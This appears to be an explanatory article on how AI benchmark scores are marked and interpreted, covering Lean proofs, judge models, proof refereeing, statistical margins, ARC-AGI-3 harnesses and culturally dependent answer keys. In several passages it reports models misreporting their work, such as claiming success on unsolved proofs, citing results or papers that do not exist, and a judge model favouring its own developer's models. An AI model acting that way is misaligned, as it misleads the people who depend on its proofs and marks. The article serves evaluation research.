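A program can completely check even a long proof if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement has been proved, unless Lean has a bug. Such bugs have occurred, but Epoch AI expects them to cause false passes extremely rarely.

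Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is only about positive whole numbers. No model could solve this item in a benchmark that accepts only proofs, while in one that also accepts disproofs, a model could earn full marks with a one-line counterexample that doesn't apply to Fermat's theorem.

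FrontierMath Erdős accepts both. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of its 68 statements in Lean, and an AI wrote the other 18 at Epoch AI's direction. These 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI says it lacks Lean expertise and is looking for experts to check them again. Epoch AI checks submissions with Comparator, a program designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Comparator guards against bad proofs, but it can't detect whether a problem was mistranslated into Lean.

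One of GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the official run was a disproof, which a mistranslation of the problem could make too easy. However, finding the counterexample took about 15 hours and $218, which suggests that it was not a trivial loophole like *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

An expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but some theorems take thousands of lines to state. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take around 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that the statement is formalized correctly is that Axiom's system proved it.

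It also matters which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the results it published in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper that proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves a corollary from the paper instead of the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

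### Judge models

For an essay, a lesson plan or a proof in ordinary prose, the tester can give a judge model the question and the response and ask for a mark. The judge must be able to work out the correct answer. If it misreads "sells four fifths of the rolls" as meaning that four fifths are left, it will pass a response that makes the same mistake and answers 65.

A reference answer makes marking easier, because the judge only has to compare the response with it. But a judge that looks mainly at the final number may pass the response in which 90 − 72 = 19 and 19 − 7 = 11. A *rubric*, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, directs the judge's attention to the steps, but it can penalise valid steps that its writer didn't foresee. Suppose one criterion is that the response finds the total of 90 rolls. A model could instead notice that a fifth of each tray is 3 rolls,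 multiply by 6 and subtract 7. That solution is correct, but it loses the mark for that criterion.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) combines a reference answer with a rubric. It has 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as cultural insensitivity. The judge passes or fails one criterion at a time, and the score is the total weight of the criteria passed divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if the positive criteria are worth 10, 6 and 4, a response that meets the first two but also triggers a 5-point penalty gets a score of (10 + 6 − 5)/20, or 55%.

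### How to validate a judge

To validate a judge, testers have people and the judge mark the same sample of responses, then compare the results. The rate of agreement can be misleading. If 85% of the responses are correct, a judge that passes all of them without reading them agrees with a perfect human marker 85% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

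κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the human agree on 90% of responses, and each marks 85% of all responses correct. If both marked at random at that rate, they would both say "correct" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both say "wrong" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time. So *pₑ* is 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

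The same 90% agreement can be impressive or worthless, depending on how many responses are correct:

| Share each marks correct | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 90% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.76 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Edgell and colleagues did more than most to validate their judge model. They compared three candidate models with four kinds of prompt, and repeated some of the runs to see whether the verdicts changed. Prompts that asked only for a verdict gave more stable results than prompts that asked for written reasoning and included worked examples. The judge they chose, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the majority verdict of experienced practitioners on 92.3% of 326 criteria, with a kappa of 0.746.

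The practitioners agreed with each other on 89.8% of verdicts, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar chance-corrected measure that works for any number of raters, was only 0.362. These figures are consistent if the practitioners passed about 91% of criteria, because two raters would then agree 84% of the time by chance. As Edgell and colleagues point out, a majority vote cancels out much of the individual raters' noise, so it is easier to agree with than one person. The judge's agreement with the majority therefore doesn't show that it is more reliable than the people. The practitioners also passed only 80.9% of the criteria when they marked the experts' reference answers, so some of the uncertainty comes from the rubric.

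Proofs are harder for a judge to mark. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors meant to lose a particular number of points, producing 48 flawed solutions, each worth between 0 and 7. A weighted kappa suits marks on a scale because it counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two human markers reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested did as well. The humans gave the same mark in only 58% of cases, but they were within one point of each other in 85%.

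### Biases of judge models

A judge's marks can agree fairly well with people's on average and still favour one of the models it compares. When the judge sees two responses side by side, its verdict may depend on which comes first. Testers can detect this position bias by swapping the responses and running the judge again, and avoid it by having the judge mark each response separately, as L2-Bench does.

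Length is harder to deal with. When Edgell and colleagues adjusted their scores for length, GPT 5.4 fell from second place to fourth, so part of the ranking depends on how much the models write. This doesn't prove that the judge rewarded padding, since a longer lesson plan may really meet more criteria.

Petrov and colleagues found more direct evidence of bias. They had experts mark 11 models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which are worth 42 points in total. Then they had three judge models mark the same solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. The table shows the average totals for six of the 11 models.

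| Solver | Experts | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The judges mostly gave far too many points. o3-mini awarded its own solutions nearly 22 times as many points as the experts did, and it ranked QwQ, one of the weakest solvers, first. o4-mini's marks were much closer to the experts', but it favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI. It overmarked the four OpenAI solvers by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Using a statistical test, Petrov and colleagues estimated the advantage at 41.3% more points. By contrast, o3-mini, also an OpenAI model, gave the company's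 models 3.7% fewer points than the others.

These judges are from early 2025, but newer ones have had similar trouble. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found that several judge models gave inflated marks. The worst was Llama 4 Maverick, whose marks were up to 0.36 too high, a large error on a scale where human markers gave the best solver an average of 0.91.

A much smaller bias can matter when the top models have similar scores. On L2-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT 5.4 by 85.5% to 84.1%, and the judge is also a Claude model. The judge marks one criterion at a time against an expert's answer, which leaves little room for a preference in style. Edgell and colleagues also found that judges from different model families agreed with each other about as well as one judge agreed with itself on repeated runs. But they haven't fully checked for self-preference, and they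 warn that systematic errors could account for the 1.4-point gap.

### Right answers with bad proofs

The experts' own marks in the USAMO study show how much final-answer marking can miss. At the time, the best models matched top human competitors on contests like the AIME, where only the final number is marked. The USAMO, the next stage of the same competition, requires proofs. The best model there, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%, and seven of the 11 models scored below 5%.

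Part of this gap is due to harder problems, but the mistakes suggest that the marking also matters a great deal. Models often checked a pattern for a few small numbers and then asserted that it always holds, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove a theorem. They also called crucial steps trivial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited results that don't exist. QwQ found the right even numbers for one problem but averaged 0.0 out of 7 on it. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed success.

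Petrov and colleagues tested most of the models within hours of the competition. Three of the four best performers came out after the competition, so contamination might have helped them. The main finding was soon out of date. Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, applies the same kind of marking to research problems. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the team collected ten problems from mathematicians who had solved them in their own work but hadn't published the solutions. The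 team itself ran four AI systems on the problems, giving them up to 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that the fix would not need checking. Even specialists sometimes found this hard to judge. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven.

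Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The fifth problem best shows what the referees added. It asks solvers to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The statement is true, and ProofCouncil, a system that has several models check each other's work, proved it correctly by a different route from the human proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof, but at the decisive step it misquoted a theorem, saying that a property holds everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere. All three referees rejected it. A program that checked only whether the answer was "prove" or "disprove" would have given both solutions full marks. A judge model that relied too heavily on the human proof might have marked ProofCouncil's proof down for differing from it.

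The rejected solutions often went through the routine parts in meticulous detail, then either said the hardest step followed from "standard arguments" or cited a paper that doesn't contain the claim. On another problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper has no such theorem. A marker who skims, or a judge model that can't look up the citation, could easily accept a solution like this.

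For this reason, scores from referees and models aren't interchangeable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its own system, Ansatz, passed all ten of these problems. But a model verified nine of the solutions, and the tenth was a partial result that the paper counted as a pass. The referees' reports can help test such verifiers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned them into a benchmark of known errors for AI proof-checkers to find, and blocked access to the First Proof website so that the checkers couldn't look up the verdicts.

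In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Every problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's run cost $36, while the run by ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as one of its models, cost $1,888. The one system built on an open-weight model solved none. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which would make its June score seven. But the June report lists only six passes, plus one problem on which a technical fault left ProofCouncil with no solution, so the comparison apparently counts that problem as solved.

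This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. Separate scores were useful because only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The marking also discouraged bluffing, because a wrong proof could get a negative score for correctness, while a blank or a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial got zero. Anthropic's system left some problems blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed.

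### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Marking can also fail to give credit for sound reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by a team at Apple in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be raised step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

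Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on easy puzzles and worse on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain point, both kinds failed completely, however much computing they used. Apple called this "complete accuracy collapse". The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, also wrote less as the puzzles passed this point. Many people took the results as evidence that the models only appeared to reason.

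Critics objected that the test required very long answers. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. If a move takes ten tokens and a model can write 64,000, the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) will fit, but the solution for 13 (8,191 moves) won't. A model that described the method instead, because the full list wouldn't fit, would get no credit. The method is short: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

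Small errors also add up over a long answer, as in GSM-Symbolic's longer problems. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) models this effect for the same four puzzles. If a model has an independent 0.999 probability of getting each move right, it completes 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

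The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. The marking program counted every response to these puzzles as a failure, so a correct answer that the task was impossible would have scored the same as nonsense.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the two most disputed puzzles and found that both sides were partly right. Models solved River Crossing even with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions, so the reported collapse came from the unsolvable versions in the test. On Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fit comfortably within the output limit.

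So the Hanoi result shows a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure without a slip. Plenty of people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. The dispute was about whether the models knew how to solve the puzzle, and a marker that accepts only a flawless list can't distinguish a slip from not knowing how.

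## How much does a score depend on chance and on the test set-up?

Even with a correct answer key and a reliable marker, a model rarely gets the same score twice. It usually picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which problems happened to be included in the test. Changing the test set-up can affect the score far more than either of these sources of chance.

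### Two meanings of one percentage

A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond can be read as a measure of how well the model does on those 198 items, or as an estimate of how well it would do on all the similar items that someone could have written. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Most people who read scores care about generalized accuracy, because they want models for tasks other than answering GPQA questions.

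The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items. In about 95% of cases, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a score of 90% on 30 items, the number in a year's AIME, the standard error is 5.5 points and the margin is about ±11 points. For the same score on 198 items, the margin is about ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

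The upper end of the first range would be 101%, so the formula is rough for short tests and high scores. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 74% to 97%. Scores near zero are also hard to interpret. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported scores of 3% or less for all the top systems of the time and treated anything below 5% as noise.

These margins are for generalized accuracy, and they assume that the items are a random sample of similar ones. GPQA Diamond isn't a random sample of graduate-level science, because it includes only questions that experts agreed on and non-experts missed. The ±4 points therefore strictly apply only to questions that would have passed the same selection. The margin also leaves out errors that more items wouldn't reduce, such as contamination.

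### What repeated runs can and can't fix

A tester can reduce some of the uncertainty by running the model several times. The size of the reduction depends on how *p*(1 − *p*) divides into *W*, the model's inconsistency on a single item, and *B*, the variation in its success rate from one item to another. With *k* attempts at each item, the squared standard error is *W*/(*nk*) for benchmark accuracy and *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) for generalized accuracy.

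Suppose a model always solves 80% of the items and solves the other 20% half the time, so that it averages 90%. Then *W* is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and *B* is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04. On 198 items, the 95% margins are:

| Attempts per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±2.8 points |

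Testers can make the first margin as small as they like by running more attempts, but the second never falls below 2.8 points, because they can't learn how the model would do on other items by repeating these.

Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a set-up with five attempts at each of the 198 questions, or 990 responses in all. The correct margin for generalized accuracy in this example is ±3.1 points. Using 990 as *n* gives a margin of only ±1.9, because it treats five attempts at one question as five different questions.

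### Comparing two models

Suppose model A solves 178 of the 198 items and model B solves 170, a difference of 4 points. If we treat the two scores as separate averages, the margin on the difference is ±6.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models took the same test, and we can compare them item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 168 | 10 |
| A wrong | 2 | 18 |

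The models differ on only 12 items, and A wins 10 of those. The margin on the difference shrinks to ±3.4 points, so A's lead is now larger than the margin. The documentation for a testing package from tidyverse, a project for the programming language R, gives the general rule:

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B]

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Comparing only the averages ignores this term and makes real differences harder to detect. If the models failed on unrelated items, the covariance would be zero and pairing wouldn't help. Outsiders can make the paired comparison only if the tester publishes each item's results.

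### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied tasks that were difficult for earlier models. Global-MMLU Lite is a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages, and some of the questions depend on culture.

They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI testers seldom use. In its simplest form, it gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

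log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Average question difficulty is set at 0. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of that difficulty and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 2. The method assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve. To estimate generalized accuracy, the researcher averages the model's chances over the whole curve instead of over the questions in the test.

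On GPQA Diamond, this method gave roughly the same accuracies as ordinary averaging but with narrower margins, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study. This is presumably in part because all 22 models' answers help to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty. The method also makes more assumptions than averaging does, and if they are wrong, the narrower margins are unjustified. For instance, its simple form assumes that each language model has a single ability for the whole test, whereas other statistical models allow it several abilities of different strengths. NIST notes that testers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

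Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. We can then be confident that one model is better at these 198 questions without knowing which would do better on another 198.

The study also estimated how hard each GPQA Diamond question was for the models. Chemistry questions were the hardest. The question writers' difficulty labels were nearly useless as a guide, since questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty. The models may find different things hard than people do, or the labels may not be accurate even for people. The way the Diamond questions were selected could also have contributed, because dropping questions that non-experts could answer would remove many of the easier ones and leave less variation in difficulty for the labels to predict.

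Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why inconsistency should be reported separately from average accuracy. In Penguins in a Table, models answer word problems about small tables of data. In Formal Fallacies, they decide whether an argument is valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both, but on the penguin task they were more consistent on each question and their accuracy varied more between questions. This suggests that the models tend to fail on particular questions, which a developer could study for a common cause. On the fallacy task, success on each question depended more on luck, which may be partly because there are only two possible answers. A model that knew the answer to 66% of the questions and guessed the rest would also average 83%.

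### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chance moves a GPQA Diamond score by a few points, while the test set-up has moved ARC-AGI-3 scores by much more. ARC Prize has documented the effect of the set-up unusually well.

Each environment is a small game on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player sees the grid and presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

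ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only the games that at least two completed. So the statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person would. The human baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who finished it. If five people finished, it is the third-best result.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for models that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring lowers the score of a model that tries things blindly until something works. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth 5/15 of the total and the first 1/15.

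As a result, a model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

### One model, two scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had recently solved well-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that controls the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there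 was room for only about 42 grids.

OpenAI's own harness kept the model's reasoning and compressed the old history instead of cutting it. With this harness, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens, presumably because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on its 55 semi-private games, which it keeps for testing commercial models. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

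| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the standard set-up and almost none in the adapted one. In the standard set-up, a little thinking was worse than none, and it isn't obvious why. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from the two set-ups and come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is nearly as large.

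Running the whole test at maximum effort also cost less in the adapted set-up ($17,332) than in the standard one ($26,098). The model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That score came from the adapted set-up. In the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher with its company's adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8% without it.

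Chance can't plausibly explain gaps like these. With 55 games, the 95% margin on a score of 70% is at most about ±12 points. Because the same model played the same games in both set-ups, the margin on the difference should be smaller than it would be for two independent scores. Chance matters more for the ranking of models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard set-up with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but we would need the results for each game to know how secure that lead is.

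### Tools and retries

Some set-ups do much more than preserve a model's memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing the model. But they also took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Retries like these raise scores even when the second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 84% of the time.

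A good set-up can also compensate for limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The model recorded the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had rejected in files that it could consult later. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices. Some of these were changes to the model, including extra training, so the result isn't due to the set-up alone.

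ARC Prize has long worried about set-ups that contain their designers' solutions. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of a game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and its strategies evidently suited only some games.

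### Which score measures the model?

One reading is that only the standard score reflects the model's own ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view in its headline. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it gives all companies' models the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize holds that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The model can write notes to itself, and deciding what to write down is arguably part of the skill being tested.

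On the other reading, the standard set-up handicaps the model by discarding its earlier reasoning. The people who set the human baseline had no code or notepad, but they remembered why they had made their last move. OpenAI's two settings are general features that any developer using its models can turn on, and they contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness tuned to particular games.

The second reading seems better for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do. A harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning can't supply an understanding of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the semi-private ones. Most of the difference between that and Astra's 99.9% must come from the models.

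The standard score is more useful for ranking models from different companies, but it isn't neutral either, because a minimal interface favours models that happen to write good notes. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he told The Decoder that he finds this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

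The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, which government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published in July 2026, makes a similar distinction. Testers should always mark every model's answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the test's purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. However, a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt risks making it fit the test items and little else.

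The boundary between model and set-up also changes over time. Testers first used prompts to elicit chains of thought, and models were later trained to produce them. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into companies' models in the same way. Testers using a standard set-up would then count as part of the model's own ability what they now exclude as outside help.

### What NIST asks testers to report

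In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines on running benchmarks, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the three stages the draft covers: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The international guide of July still links to the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

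The draft advises testers to document their settings, including the number of attempts per item, and to estimate the uncertainty in their results from both the randomness of the model's responses and the choice of items. They should also qualify their claims and warn readers that other factors, such as the format of the prompt, may cause variation that the statistics don't capture. NIST recommends that testers consider publishing results for each item alongside the overall score, and describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. If companies followed this advice, outsiders could make the paired comparison described above, and readers would at least have an explanation for differences like the one between 70.3% and 100%.

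Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that NIST's draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails a random 10%. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but nobody can predict when the second will fail, and it has only a 59% chance of completing any given task five times in a row. The comment calls for making repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

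Their evidence comes from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They also found that agents often failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. They call the findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

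NIST's approach makes sense if the aim is to estimate average accuracy. With a budget of 990 responses, a tester learns more from one attempt at each of 990 items than from five attempts at each of 198. But one attempt per item can't show how consistent a model is on that item, so anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised needs repeated runs. At the September price, five such runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up would cost about $130,000.

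## What happens to the answer key when the answer depends on culture?

Repeated runs can show how reliably a model matches an answer key, but not whether the key is right for the person asking. Unlike the bakery problem, the question "What do people here eat before work?" has different answers in Cairo and Cardiff. People in the two cities may also disagree about whether a guest behaved politely. Whoever writes the key to such a question has to decide whose answer counts. A model that misses the answer may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well without knowing the local facts.

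### Four ways culture enters a question

The most obvious way an answer can depend on culture is through a local fact. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats. They leave a packet of tissues on the seat, and a model that has never come across the custom can't deduce it.

Local norms affect what people should conclude from the same events, so two people can both reason soundly and reach opposite conclusions. In a story from *NormAd*, a benchmark by Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), Michael eats dinner at a friend's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the answer key, this isn't acceptable in Egypt, because guests there leave a little food to show that they appreciated the meal and that there was plenty. A British host would usually take the empty plate as a compliment.

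Phrases can also carry meanings that their individual words don't. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) asks for the practical lesson of an Igbo proverb, that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach. A literal translation preserves the image, but someone who has never heard the proverb in use has to guess the lesson. On *KULTURE Bench* (2024), a Korean benchmark, models did worse on idioms and poetry than on modern texts and news, and chain-of-thought reasoning did little to help models that lacked the cultural knowledge.

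A problem that seems neutral can contain hidden assumptions. In one GSM8K problem, the tooth fairy pays Sharon $5 for her first tooth, $1 for each of the next three and $0.50 for each of the last two. A child who has never heard of the tooth fairy can still get $9 from the numbers given, but first has to make sense of someone paying for teeth. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) notes a less visible assumption in problems about "third-graders", which rely on the American school system. A Pakistani pupil would be in Class 3.

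### Why translating an English test isn't enough

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, is one of the tests that developers translate most often. The questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, are about what is wrong by the moral standards of the United States, and they still are when translated into Yoruba. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) calls this dimension "aboutness", meaning what people care to convey, and lists it alongside shared background knowledge, values and linguistic form, which is the only one that translation changes.

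*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of MMLU has this problem. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question got a tag if at least half of its reviewers chose that tag, and 792 questions (28%) got at least one.

The required knowledge was mostly Western. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian for 4% and African for 1.1%. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%. In the humanities, 68% of questions needed such knowledge, compared with at most 30 of the 950 questions in science, technology and mathematics. The sample gives every subject equal weight, but MMLU's subjects vary in size, so the 28% figure is an average over subjects rather than the share of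 the whole exam.

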